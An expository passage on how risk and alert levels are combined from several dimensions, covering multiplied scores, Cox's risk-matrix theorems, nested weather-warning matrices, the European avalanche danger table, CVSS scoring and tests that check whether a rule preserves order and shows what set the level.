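Suppose an official rates a stadium on scales of 0 to 100 and gives it 100 for consequence, 90 for vulnerability and 0 for threat, because the police know of no plot. Its risk score is then 0, the same as an empty field's. A threat score of 1 would raise the product to 9,000. While the threat score is 0, better doors or more guards can't change the product, however much they reduce vulnerability.

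Starting the scale at 1, as FMEA does, keeps a single score from making the product zero, but the lowest rank can still reduce the result greatly. A better remedy is to replace an unproven zero with the highest value that the evidence doesn't rule out. A flood barrier that has never failed in 100 years could still have a 3% annual chance of failure, because a barrier with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of going 100 years without failing. If a failure would cost £50 million, the expected loss could be as high as £1.5 million a year. The designer can then report a range from zero to £1.5 million, which gives an emergency planner much more information than the zero alone.

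### Threat × vulnerability × consequence against an intelligent attacker

The formula that works for floods has problems when applied to terrorism. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that it ignores correlations between its factors and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. Cox has also proved theorems about the limits of risk matrices.

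Correlation can reverse a ranking. For example, a station and a port might each face a 10% chance of attack in a year, with a successful attack doing equal damage at either. The station's defences would fail against 30% of attacks at any hour. The port's defences would fail against 40% of attacks at night but none by day, an average of 20%. Multiplying the averages gives a 3% chance of a successful attack on the station and 2% on the port. But attackers who know the guards' schedule will strike the port at night, which raises its chance of a successful attack to 4%.

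Using the chance of failure given an attack, which is 40% for the port, fixes this example. The National Research Council agrees that analysts could in principle multiply conditional probabilities this way, but it concluded that the product is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a choice that affects one factor also changes the others. Stronger night patrols at the port might lead the attackers to target the station instead, whereas a higher river wall doesn't change a storm's path.

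The defender's own analysis can change the threat as well. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who picks the middle target on the defender's list, ranked from most to least likely. Any ranking the defender produces is then wrong. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, even a random ranking turns out to be correct.

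Keeping the list secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect fully against one, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. An attacker with no further information chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

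Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time, so the overall chance of a successful attack by A is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Protecting only against B leaves 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.12 × 1,000,000 = 180,000 expected deaths. Protecting partly against both leaves (0.6 + 0.12) × 200,000 = 144,000. The best defence is therefore different from the one in the first version, even though the defender's initial success rates for A and B are the same.

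Ezell and colleagues, whose work Brown and Cox criticised, regarded expected consequences as a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell also argued that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have. That seems right, but it counts against any single probability of attack, even one that isn't multiplied by anything. Cox instead proposes modelling the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the defender best off. This needs assumptions about the attacker's aims, which may be just as hard to establish.

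Cox's objection about spending applies to natural hazards too. Suppose one risk has an expected loss of £10 million a year and another £4 million, and the budget covers work on only one. If the money would cut the larger risk by 10% or the smaller one by half, it would save £1 million a year on the first or £2 million on the second. Choosing the larger risk because it ranks higher would therefore save less, even if every number in the ranking were correct.

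### Are scored products good enough for screening?

Many practitioners multiply ranks despite knowing the objections. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers safety checks in radiotherapy, says that its occurrence and detection scales are highly non-linear, but keeps the product for consistency and convenience. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* quotes the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard calling scoring methods "borderline or worthless", but accepts that they are adequate in many situations if people understand their limits.

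Wheeler calls every risk priority number nonsense, but concedes that doing an FMEA before production, when there are no data, is better than doing nothing. This is a reason to list the failures and think about each one, which engineers could do without multiplying scores.

A product is easier to defend as a screen, which only has to pick out cases for a closer look. False alarms are acceptable as long as the screen seldom misses a serious case. Judged against the action priority table, a cut-off of 100 missed 7.8% of the High faults in Barsalou's simulation. In Barsalou's printed version of the table, every High combination with a product below 100 has a severity of at least 7, so also flagging every severity of 7 or more would catch them all. The traditional method in Ontario had a similar safeguard at a severity of 8 and, in the main comparison, missed none of the seven cases the table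 rated High. However, these results measure agreement with another set of judgements, not with actual accidents.

A product of ranks is harder to defend as the basis for a public alert level, because the level triggers action without further review of each case. William Levinson, replying to Wheeler's article, suggests multiplying the dollar cost of a failure by the probability that it occurs and the probability that it goes undetected. If the figures are uncertain, engineers can calculate optimistic, likely and pessimistic versions. If one risk's optimistic figure is higher than another's pessimistic figure, the first risk ranks higher wherever the true values fall within those ranges.

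## Reading the level from a lookup table

With a lookup table, the forecaster or engineer just finds the right cell instead of doing arithmetic on ranks. The car industry's action priority table works this way and has 1,000 cells.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) includes a much smaller lookup table for software flaws. It combines how far a flaw could disrupt an organisation's mission with how much it could harm the public.

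| Role in the mission | Minimal public harm | Material public harm | Irreversible public harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
| Support | Medium | Medium | High |
| Essential | High | High | High |

If we number the categories from 1 to 3 on each side, every cell matches the higher of the two numbers, so this table applies the worst-dimension rule. But the designer could change any cell without changing the others. If the two dimensions were dangerous only together, the bottom right cell could be High and all the rest Low.

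### What formulas can't reproduce

A product or a minimum can also handle one pair of dimensions that are dangerous only together, but two pairs are harder. Suppose a coastal town floods from the sea when a high tide meets an onshore gale, and from its river when heavy rain falls on saturated ground. Other pairings, such as a high tide with saturated ground or a gale with heavy rain, do no harm. A table for these four yes-or-no dimensions has 16 cells, and a local engineer could complete it within minutes.

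No weighted sum can reproduce the table's alarms. Suppose the tide, gale, rain and saturated ground add a, b, c and d points. The alarm must sound for tide with gale (a + b) and for rain with saturated ground (c + d), so a + b + c + d must be at least twice the cut-point. It must stay silent for tide with saturated ground (a + d) and for gale with rain (b + c), so the same total must be less than twice the cut-point, which is a contradiction. A product of positive scores fails for the same reason, because its logarithm is a sum. A power mean also fails, because putting a cut-point on it is the same as putting one on a sum of powers. The maximum fails too, because it would sound the alarm for a high tide alone or a gale alone.

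The freedom to fill in each cell separately is also a table's main weakness, because the levels can be inconsistent with each other or with the actual danger.

### Cox's conditions for a two-way table

The most common table is the risk matrix, with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Its colours show the level, from green for the lowest to red for the highest. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked when these colours can agree with the underlying risk, defined as likelihood × impact. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains Cox's three conditions and most of the proofs.

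- **Weak consistency:** every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a line that rises from a green cell to a red one, with likelihood and impact both increasing, must cross a cell of another colour on the way.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get equal colours, at least at the extremes. A cell is red if its risks match those in other red cells and none is as low as a risk in a green cell. Green cells follow the reverse rule, and cells that overlap with both are yellow.

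Weak consistency implies that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers impacts from 0.4 to 0.6 and a red cell beside it covers impacts from 0.6 to 0.8, both with likelihoods from 0.6 to 0.8. An impact of 0.59 and a likelihood of 0.79 would then be green with a risk of 0.47, while an impact and likelihood of 0.61 would be red with a risk of only 0.37.

However narrow the cells are, some points in a green cell have a higher risk than some points in the red cell next to it. All the points with a given risk n lie on the curve likelihood = n / impact, which slopes downwards. Cell edges are vertical or horizontal, so a curve through the middle of an edge between green and red always crosses it. Just above the curve on the green side the risk is more than n, and just below it on the red side the risk is less than n. The proof uses only the downward slope, so it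 works for any measure of risk that rises with both dimensions, not just the product.

Weak consistency still allows a red cell to touch a green cell at a corner if the red cell is higher on both dimensions. Betweenness rules this out, because a line through the corner would go straight from green to red. A matrix with both red and green cells therefore needs at least one more colour.

The bottom row and leftmost column can't contain a red cell either, provided the lowest categories start at zero. An event with almost no impact carries almost no risk, however likely it is, and the green corner cell contains larger risks. Under all three conditions, a three-colour matrix with four equal categories on each side can be coloured in only one way.

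| Likelihood | Impact 0–0.25 | Impact 0.25–0.5 | Impact 0.5–0.75 | Impact 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5–0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

The lowest risk in the red cells and the highest risk in the green cells are both 0.25. The three-by-three version has green in the same places, one red cell in the top right corner, and yellow everywhere else.

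The bottom right cell is troubling because a 24% chance of the worst possible outcome is green. Making it red would break weak consistency, since the cell also contains chances close to zero. A better solution is to make the lowest likelihood category much narrower, for example below 1%, so that a green cell there means a small risk.

Many real matrices don't meet these conditions. A review in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found that most of the papers it examined had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

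### When a matrix does worse than a coin toss

Even a sensibly coloured matrix can mislead if severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. Suppose a two-by-two matrix rates a hazard low if its likelihood and impact are both below 0.5, high if both are above 0.5, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that every hazard's likelihood equals 0.75 minus its impact.

| Impact | Likelihood | Rating | Actual risk |
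|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every hazard rated low has a risk above 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a risk below it. The matrix is therefore wrong whenever it ranks one of these hazards above another, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. The product is largest when likelihood and impact are balanced, and the balanced hazards fall below both cut-offs, so the matrix rates them low.

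Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" when more severe accidents tend to be rarer. This pattern is not unusual, because people usually work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Cox also finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data on infections from blood transfusions. Drinking water was another obvious candidate because water agencies use matrices widely, but little of the monitoring data translates readily into a risk to health.

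Twelve infections were each given a severity from 10, for minimal injury, to 100,000, for death or permanent harm. Their frequencies were Canadian estimates from 1987 to 1996, mostly for blood donors, and ranged from 8 in 10 million to 9 in 10. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, the kind of negative correlation that Cox identified as a problem for such tables.

The matrix still made no ranking errors on the real infections. It rated two common viruses medium, with risks of 40 and 90, and the other ten infections low, with risks from about 0.003 to 3. This ranks 20 of the 66 pairs and leaves the other 46 tied. HIV is rated low along with TT virus, which has the lowest severity score and about 30 times HIV's calculated risk.

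The matrix made an error only after the researchers added four cases generated from a curve fitted to the data. It rated two of these medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated TT virus low, with an observed risk of 3. Such a reversal is therefore possible with realistic numbers, but the study does not show how common it is. The test was also easy, because the matrix put ten of 12 hazards in one category, which left few chances for error. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices only to inform decisions and start discussions, and they advise users to consider first whether frequency and severity are negatively correlated.

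Levine, another critic, proposes logarithmic scales, so that each category is, say, ten times the one below. This suits hazards that range from trivial to catastrophic, and fewer very different risks share a cell. It doesn't remove the reversals, because curves of equal risk still slope downwards on logarithmic axes.

### The case for keeping matrices

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) accepts all of Cox's criticisms but argues that they matter less than they seem to. No method can reliably rank more than a small fraction of random pairs, and the order of the third and fourth risks on a list rarely matters if both need attention. Managers are responsible for allocating money and shouldn't expect a matrix to do it for them. Talbot argues that most of the flaws arise only when people use a matrix in isolation, without clear definitions or a cost-benefit check. In a later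 article, Talbot compares testing a matrix on its own to a laboratory toxicity test, which doesn't reflect how people take a drug.

Talbot helped to develop software that builds risk matrices, so this isn't a neutral view. It is still a reasonable defence of using a matrix in a workshop, where participants know the risks, can argue about them, and can overrule the colour. The defence is weaker for a public warning, because the public sees only the level and acts on it.

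Adding likelihood and consequence can give different priorities from multiplying them, although Talbot's article, which adds them in its example, says the result would be the same. With ranks from 1 to 5, (5, 1) scores higher than (3, 2) when we add the ranks (6 against 5) but lower when we multiply them (5 against 6).

### Weather warnings with nested classes

The UK Met Office pioneered the use of matrices for weather warnings more than a decade ago. The World Meteorological Organization has since endorsed the approach, and services in Indonesia, South Africa and Barbados have adopted it.

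Taggart and Wilke find three problems with the matrix as published. First, some cells in its lowest likelihood row are yellow, and an earlier description of the system defines that row as any chance below 20%, with no lower limit. Read literally, this would put the country under a permanent yellow warning, because there is always some chance of severe weather. Second, the impact classes are separate, so the chance of severe impacts doesn't count towards the chance of moderate ones. Third, the forecaster ticks only one cell, which leaves out the rest of the forecast. Taggart and Wilke add that the Met Office's practice seems better than its diagram, since forecasters require at least a small likelihood before they warn.

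Their alternative uses nested classes, such as "moderate or worse". The forecaster picks one cell in each column, and the warning level is the highest level among those cells. This is their example for 24-hour rainfall in Sydney, with the colours worked out from the scoring weights they give.

| Chance | More than 100 mm (moderate or worse) | More than 150 mm (severe or worse) | More than 200 mm (extreme) |
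|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Orange | Red | Red |
| 40% to under 70% | Yellow | Orange | Red |
| 10% to under 40% | Yellow | Yellow | Orange |
| Under 10% | None | None | None |

In the first section, separate classes gave no warning for chances of 9%, 9% and 9%, but a yellow warning for 11%, 0% and 0%. With nested classes, the first forecast becomes 27%, 18% and 9%. Its cells are yellow, yellow and none, so the service issues a yellow warning, as it still does for the second forecast.

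The more dangerous forecast now gets the same level as the other one, rather than a lower one. One more percentage point on extreme rain would take it to orange. Nesting guarantees that if one forecast gives at least as high a chance as another in every nested class, its level is at least as high. Its cell in each column is at least as high up, and the colours never drop as we move up a column, so its highest colour can't be lower.

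The same method can cover parallel hazards if the classes include both. Taggart and Wilke describe a service that counts a storm as moderate or worse if hailstones reach 20 millimetres "and/or" gusts reach 25 metres per second. Their mathematical definition of this class, however, requires both, so a storm with 60-millimetre hail and a light breeze would belong to no class. A reviewer should check for this error, because writing "and" instead of "or" turns a worst-dimension rule into an all-of rule.

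### Setting the cut-offs and scoring the forecasts

The percentages in the table can be derived from the losses caused by false alarms and missed events. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of F, a missed event causes a loss of M, and the chance of the event is p. Staying silent has an expected loss of p × M, and warning has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. Warning has the lower expected loss when p is more than F / (F + M).

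Taggart and Wilke apply this to an imaginary river town. Above 3 metres the river floods a causeway, and residents consider a miss as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off is 50%. Above 4 metres it closes the primary school, a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and the cut-off is 25%. Above 6 metres it isolates a third of the town, a miss is four times as bad, and the cut-off is 20%.

The same penalties can be used to score forecasters afterwards. The rainfall table has three columns, each with cut-offs at 10%, 40% and 70%, so each forecast involves nine decisions. For a cut-off of p, a false alarm scores p, a miss scores 1 − p, and a correct decision scores zero. The forecast's score is the total, and lower is better.

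In the Sydney example, the forecaster put the chance of more than 100 millimetres in the 40–70% row and the other two chances in the 10–40% row, and 136 millimetres fell. In the first column, the forecast was below the 70% cut-off for an event that happened, which scores 0.3. In each of the other two columns, it was above the 10% cut-off for an event that didn't happen, which scores 0.1. The total is 0.5. A forecaster who had put all three chances in the bottom row would have scored 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8.

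Under this scoring, where lower is better, forecasters do best by giving their honest opinion. If a forecaster believes the chance is q, going above a cut-off of p has an expected score of p × (1 − q), and staying below has an expected score of (1 − p) × q. The first minus the second is p − q, so going above is better exactly when q is higher than p. In a simulation of a million days, a forecaster who followed the instructions averaged 0.066. With the same information, a forecaster who warned too readily and another who warned too rarely each averaged 0.069. One who never warned averaged 0.418.

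A service can also give some decisions more weight than others. In the river town, the residents consider the decision between orange and red ten times as important as the one between no warning and yellow. These weights can change which forecasting system scores better. Taggart and Wilke scored three systems at 177 rain gauges for 17 December 2023, when Tropical Cyclone Jasper brought extreme rain to north-east Queensland. On the last forecast before the rain, a European system scored better than an Australian one when all nine decisions counted equally, but the Australian one scored better when only the decision whether to warn at all counted. One day isn't enough to tell which system is better, but the example shows why a service should fix the weights before it sees the results.

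### Forty-five cells for avalanches

Avalanche forecasters in Europe use a table with three dimensions. Müller, Techel and Mitterer (2025), in *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool*, explain how the European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS) built the latest version. It assigns one of five danger levels, from 1 (low) to 5 (very high), according to three factors:

- How unstable the snow is at its weakest points: very poor, poor or fair. If stability is good everywhere, the danger is level 1 without further steps.
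- How common those weak points are: many, some or a few.
- How large an avalanche could get, from size 1, which is unlikely to bury a person, to size 5, which can devastate the landscape.

That gives 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 cells. Small groups of forecasters had filled in most of the earlier tables without recording how they chose the levels. For the new one, the organisers asked forecasters across Europe to fill in the cells without discussing their answers before submitting them. Forecasters could name a second choice, or leave a cell blank if the combination seemed implausible.

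The organisers received 60 replies and added 14 from their own working group and 2 from data studies, for a total of 76 from 12 countries. The working group had filled in the table in 2019 and again in 2022, so some of its members are probably counted twice. Each cell shows the median answer. If the middle half of the answers included another level, the table shows that level in brackets.

| Stability | Weak points | Avalanche size | Level chosen | Share of answers |
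|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | Many | 5 | 5 | 99% |
| Fair | A few | 1 | 1 | 97% |
| Very poor | Many | 3 | 4 | 85% |
| Poor | Some | 3 | 3 | 84% |
| Very poor | Some | 3 | 3, with 4 in brackets | 66% |

On average, 67% of the answers agreed on a cell's level. Agreement was 55% or less in seven cells, and only 18 cells had a clear majority and needed no second level. Agreement was strongest at the two ends of the scale, where the choice is easiest. Answers also differed by country. Five cells were at level 5 in the average Scottish answers, compared with only two in the Norwegian and Swiss answers.

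The services then tried the table in daily forecasting. *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool* (Techel, Müller and colleagues, 2026) covers this trial in the second part of the study. Forecasters almost never used some cells, so the levels in those cells remain untested, and the organisers removed the colour from six of them. In four other cells, forecasters nearly always chose the same level, so the organisers deleted the level in brackets. About half the cells still show two levels.

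Two of the unsettled cells are among those forecasters use most. For poor stability at some points with size 2 avalanches, the suggested level is 2, but services that depart from the table more freely often issue level 3. Services that follow the table closely mostly issue level 3 when they have rated stability, frequency or size as worse than this. Müller and colleagues conclude that the table's structure affects how forecasters use it. It's hard to tell from the published levels whether the two groups see different snow or describe the same snow differently.

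Müller and colleagues regard disagreement about the inputs as the main obstacle to consistency, and a better table can't remove it. They consider the term "some" especially vague, because it covers everything between rare and abundant. They suggest better data, more training, and combining the separate judgements of several forecasters.

The table combines the factors of a single avalanche problem. For days with more than one problem, its instructions add a second rule, which is to start from the highest main level. Suppose a storm brings 40 centimetres of new snow and strong wind. Small loose-snow avalanches rate level 2, possibly 3. New-snow slabs rate level 3, and wind slabs rate level 3, or possibly 4 if they can reach size 3. The forecaster starts from 3 and then judges whether 4 is justified. If several problems affect the same slopes, the forecaster also has to judge whether the combined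 danger deserves a higher level than the table gives for any one of them.

### From a formula to 270 groups of software flaws

Each new dimension multiplies the number of cells by its number of categories. With five categories per dimension, a table has 25 cells for two dimensions, 125 for three and 15,625 for six. Experts can discuss 45 cells one by one, but they can't do that for many thousands.

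The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) faced this problem on a far larger scale. It rates flaws in software from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low. Until version 4.0 it used a formula. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) prints the one from version 3.1, which for most flaws is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

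Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a limit of 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality (leaked secrets), integrity (altered data) and availability (lost service). Each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four terms are higher when someone can attack remotely, without special effort, without an account and without a user's help. A flaw with the worst value on every term has an impact of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 and an exploitability of 3.89, which gives a score of 9.8.

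This formula multiplies the conditions for an attack, which makes sense because an attack depends on all of them. But it then adds the result to the impact, so a flaw that is easy to exploit but does no damage would score 3.9, even though it is not a danger. The designers therefore needed an extra rule that sets the score to zero when the impact is zero.

Flaws that let an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component have a stranger impact formula. With s for the part in square brackets above, it is:

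Impact = 7.52 × (s − 0.029) − 3.25 × (s − 0.02)¹⁵

The fifteenth power makes the curve turn down once s passes about 0.895, so more damage would then mean a lower score. No flaw scores below a less damaging one, though, because the only possible value above that point is the maximum, 0.915, and its impact of 6.05 is still higher than the 5.97 of the next combination down. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, said the equation had unintuitive features that the specification didn't justify, and set out to check it against the opinions of the system's own experts.

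Version 4.0 of CVSS starts from expert opinion. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, gives about 15 million possible combinations of ratings. The designers first reduced these to six broader dimensions, which CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* sets out as decision tables.

| Broader dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
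| Access the attacker needs | 3 |
| Complexity and special conditions | 2 |
| Harm to the vulnerable system | 3 |
| Harm to other systems, including safety | 3 |
| Whether attacks or working methods are known | 3 |
| Whether serious harm affects something the user considers vital | 2 |

These levels allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 324 combinations, but 54 are impossible because serious harm can't affect something vital if the vulnerable system suffers no serious harm. That leaves 270 groups.

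Experts then compared the groups in pairs and judged which was more severe. Sorting n items takes roughly n × log₂ n comparisons, which is about 2,200 for 270 groups and 360 million for 15 million combinations. At a minute per comparison, sorting the groups would take about 36 hours and sorting the combinations about 680 years. Even short sorting tasks can give inconsistent results. In *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021), experts ordered a set of CVSS cases three times, in sessions that averaged 1.4 hours, and one expert's three orderings differed.

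The designers used the Elo method from chess to turn the comparisons into a ranking. Each comparison counts as a match, and the group judged more severe gains points. The larger the gap in points, the more likely an expert is to rate the higher-scoring group as more severe. In the usual chess version, a gap of 100 points corresponds to a probability of about 64%.

The next step was to decide where the Critical, High and Medium severity bands begin. The ranking draws on many judgements, but only five of the committee's more than 30 members marked these boundaries on the ranked list. The designers averaged the five members' choices and, within each band, gave the same score to groups with similar points.

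The designers wanted every change in a rating to move the score by at least 0.1. According to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), the lookup table gives the score for the worst case in each group. Milder cases get a small deduction. A mild case in one group can therefore score lower than a severe case in the group below. FIRST accepts this overlap because experts often disagreed about the order of neighbouring groups.

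CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the response to software flaws, goes further and drops the numerical scores, because people often misuse them. Its table converts the six levels directly into a rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical. CERT/CC says the results match the official calculator's. If any group's worst case scores exactly 9.0, they can't all match, because the calculator's deduction would lower the group's milder cases to High while CERT/CC's table would still rate them Critical.

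The Elo method doesn't guarantee order preservation. If the experts' comparisons were inconsistent, a group that is at least as bad as another on all six dimensions could end up with fewer points. A computer can quickly check all 36,315 pairs among the 270 groups for this.

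## Testing whether a rule keeps the order and shows the cause

A reviewer can learn most of what matters about a rule by checking single steps and a few extreme profiles. Most rules don't need a comparison of every pair of cases, although a computer could do one for the 270 groups of software flaws. Testing the order first saves work, because a rule that passes needs far fewer checks for eclipsing and ambiguity.

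### Raising one dimension at a time

A rule with four dimensions, each graded from 1 to 4, has 4⁴ = 256 cells. From each cell, the reviewer raises each dimension below grade 4 by one grade, one dimension at a time, and compares the alert levels before and after. The rule passes if the level never falls. Each dimension has three possible one-grade rises for each of the 64 combinations of the other three, which makes 192 comparisons per dimension and 768 in total.

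Checking only single steps is enough because a chain of them leads from any profile to any other that is at least as bad on every dimension. If the level never falls on a single step, it can't fall over the whole chain. Checking all such pairs directly would take 9,744 comparisons. The 45-cell avalanche table has 96 single steps to check, and the car industry's action priority table has 2,700.

A composite with non-negative weights keeps the order in theory, but the software that implements it may not, because programmers add rounding, caps and special cases. A reviewer can test a formula on a grid of inputs that includes the values just above and below each cut-point.

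A table often fails the test because of a mistake in one cell. If (3, 2, 2, 1) is orange and (3, 2, 3, 1) is yellow, at least one colour is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The test also doesn't detect a table that is consistently wrong, such as one with "low" in all 256 cells.

### One dimension at its worst, then all of them middling

To test for eclipsing, the reviewer sets one dimension to its worst grade and the rest to their best, as in (4, 1, 1, 1), and repeats this for each dimension. The rule passes if every one of these profiles gets at least the level that the service would give that hazard alone. If the rule has already passed the order test, these four profiles are enough to check all 175 cells that contain a 4, because each of those cells is at least as bad as one of the four.

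Testing a rule only with one dimension at its worst grade can make the rule look better than it is. With a danger point of 50, for example, a power mean with an exponent of 3 gives a danger alert for (100, 0, 0) but not for (50, 0, 0). The reviewer should therefore repeat the test with that dimension at the danger point.

To test for ambiguity, the reviewer sets every dimension to the highest grade that is safe on its own. If danger starts at 4, the profile is (3, 3, 3, 3), and the rule passes if it doesn't raise the top alarm. One profile is again enough after the order test, because the other 80 cells without a 4 are no worse in any dimension. The reviewer can therefore check with five profiles whether the top alarm is right in all 256 cells.

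A rule that triggers an alarm at (3, 3, 3, 3) may still be right if the harms from moderate hazards add up, as those from heat and pollution seemed to in Monterrey. In that case, the service should record its evidence and the mildest combination that warrants an alarm, and test the rule on that combination instead.

Both tests assume that the dimensions are parallel hazards. If they are instead factors of a single hazard, and the best grade, 1, means zero, then (4, 1, 1, 1) should produce no warning.

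### Every rule on the same cases

The table below shows each rule's result for the three cases from the first section and two more near the danger point of 50. D has one hazard exactly at 50, and E has three just below it. The hazards are parallel, so the alarm should sound only for A, C and D.

The lookup table in this comparison sorts each score into a category from 1 to 4 (0–24, 25–49, 50–74 and 75–100). Its alert level is the highest category, plus one if at least two hazards are in category 4. The last row, leximax, is a ranking that compares the worst hazards first.

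| Rule, and where the alarm starts | A = (90, 10, 10) | B = (40, 40, 40) | C = (90, 80, 80) | D = (50, 0, 0) | E = (49, 49, 49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Alarm | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |
| Maximum, 50 | 90, alarm | 40 | 90, alarm | 50, alarm | 49 |
| Mean, 50 | 36.7 | 40 | 83.3, alarm | 16.7 | 49 |
| Sum, 100 | 110, alarm | 120, alarm | 250, alarm | 50 | 147, alarm |
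| Power mean with exponent 3, 50 | 62.5, alarm | 40 | 83.6, alarm | 34.7 | 49 |
| Product, 50³ = 125,000 | 9,000 | 64,000 | 576,000, alarm | 0 | 117,649 |
| Lookup table, level 3 | 4, alarm | 2 | 5, alarm | 3, alarm | 2 |
| Leximax, third place | 2nd, alarm | 5th | 1st, alarm | 3rd, alarm | 4th |

The maximum, this lookup table and leximax get all five cases right. The power mean gets A, B and C right and fails only on D, so a reviewer who tested only those first three cases would have passed it. The mean, the sum and the product all rank B above A, and no choice of cut-point can correct that.

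### Never reversing the order, and registering every worsening

All four kinds of rule can avoid reversing the order. A much stricter requirement is that the result must rise whenever any dimension does, and the maximum can't meet it. In the 256-cell example, the maximum changes in only 144 of the 768 single steps, or 19%, because it rises only when a step sets a new highest grade.

The sum of the grades changes in all 768 one-grade steps, but some of those changes are lost when the service groups the sums into alert levels. Going from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (4, 4, 4, 4) takes 12 steps by any route, so a rule would need at least 13 levels to raise the alert level at every step. With four levels, at most three of the 12 steps can raise the published level.

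Suppose the service averages the four grades and rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves going up. The level then changes in 192 of the 768 steps, or 25%, compared with 19% under the maximum. The gain is small and the drawback is serious, because (4, 1, 1, 1) now gets level 2 instead of 4. A designer who prefers an average because it "uses all the data" should do this count before deciding. If every worsening has to be visible, the service will have to show it separately from the level.

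### Comparing the worst first, then the second worst

Leximax is the leximin rule described earlier, renamed because high numbers here mean danger. With grades from 1 to 4, we can sort the grades in each profile from worst to best and read them as one number. The profile (1, 4, 2, 1) becomes 4211, which ranks above 4111 and 3333.

Under this rule, the worst dimension takes priority, because a single 4 outranks any number of 3s. The other dimensions still count, because raising any grade raises the combined number. However, a single 4 should not always outrank four 3s if the hazards strongly reinforce each other.

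The 256 profiles produce 35 different numbers, which is too many for an alert scale because nobody could remember what to do at each level. One number is for profiles with a worst grade of 1, four are for a worst grade of 2, ten for 3, and 20 for 4. Five dimensions with five grades each would produce 126 numbers.

A simpler version ranks cases by their highest grade and breaks ties by the sum of the grades, if adding the grades is meaningful. It has 22 classes, the fewest possible for a rule that always puts the worst grade first and moves to a higher class whenever any grade worsens. Each case in the following list is more dangerous than the one before: (1, 1, 1, 1), then (2, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2, 2), then (3, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 3, 3, 3), then (4, 1, 1, 1) to (4, 4, 4, 4), with one grade rising by one step at a time within each range. The list has 1 + 4 + 7 + 10 = 22 entries, and each needs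 its own class.

Cutting the 35 leximax classes wherever the highest grade changes reproduces the maximum rule. Adding a cut where a second dimension reaches 4 splits the top 20 classes into two groups of ten, which makes five levels. This is the same idea as the extra level in the lookup table above. Leximax may therefore be more useful for deciding where to add a level than as a scale itself.

### Can a reader tell what set the level?

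For the last test, the reviewer gives the notice, as the public would see it, to someone who hasn't seen the measurements and asks which dimension accounts for the level. The notice passes if that person answers correctly for every test profile, including (4, 1, 1, 1) and its three rearrangements. If the notice shows only the level, any rule that treats the dimensions alike will fail.

The smallest useful addition to the alert level is the name of the dimension that set it, like the main pollutant in the AQI. When two dimensions share the highest grade, naming only one could mislead people vulnerable to the other, so the notice should name every dimension that would produce the level on its own. Under the maximum rule, with four dimensions and four grades, this allows 46 different notices, compared with four for the level alone and 256 for the grades of all four dimensions.

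Other rules need different wording. With a weighted sum, several small contributions may have produced the level together, so the service can publish the points from each dimension. If the level includes a bonus for two severe hazards, the notice should name both, because neither would have been enough alone.

Publishing the full profile always passes, provided readers know the rule, but it works best underneath a level that tells them what to do.

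### Separate scales for space weather

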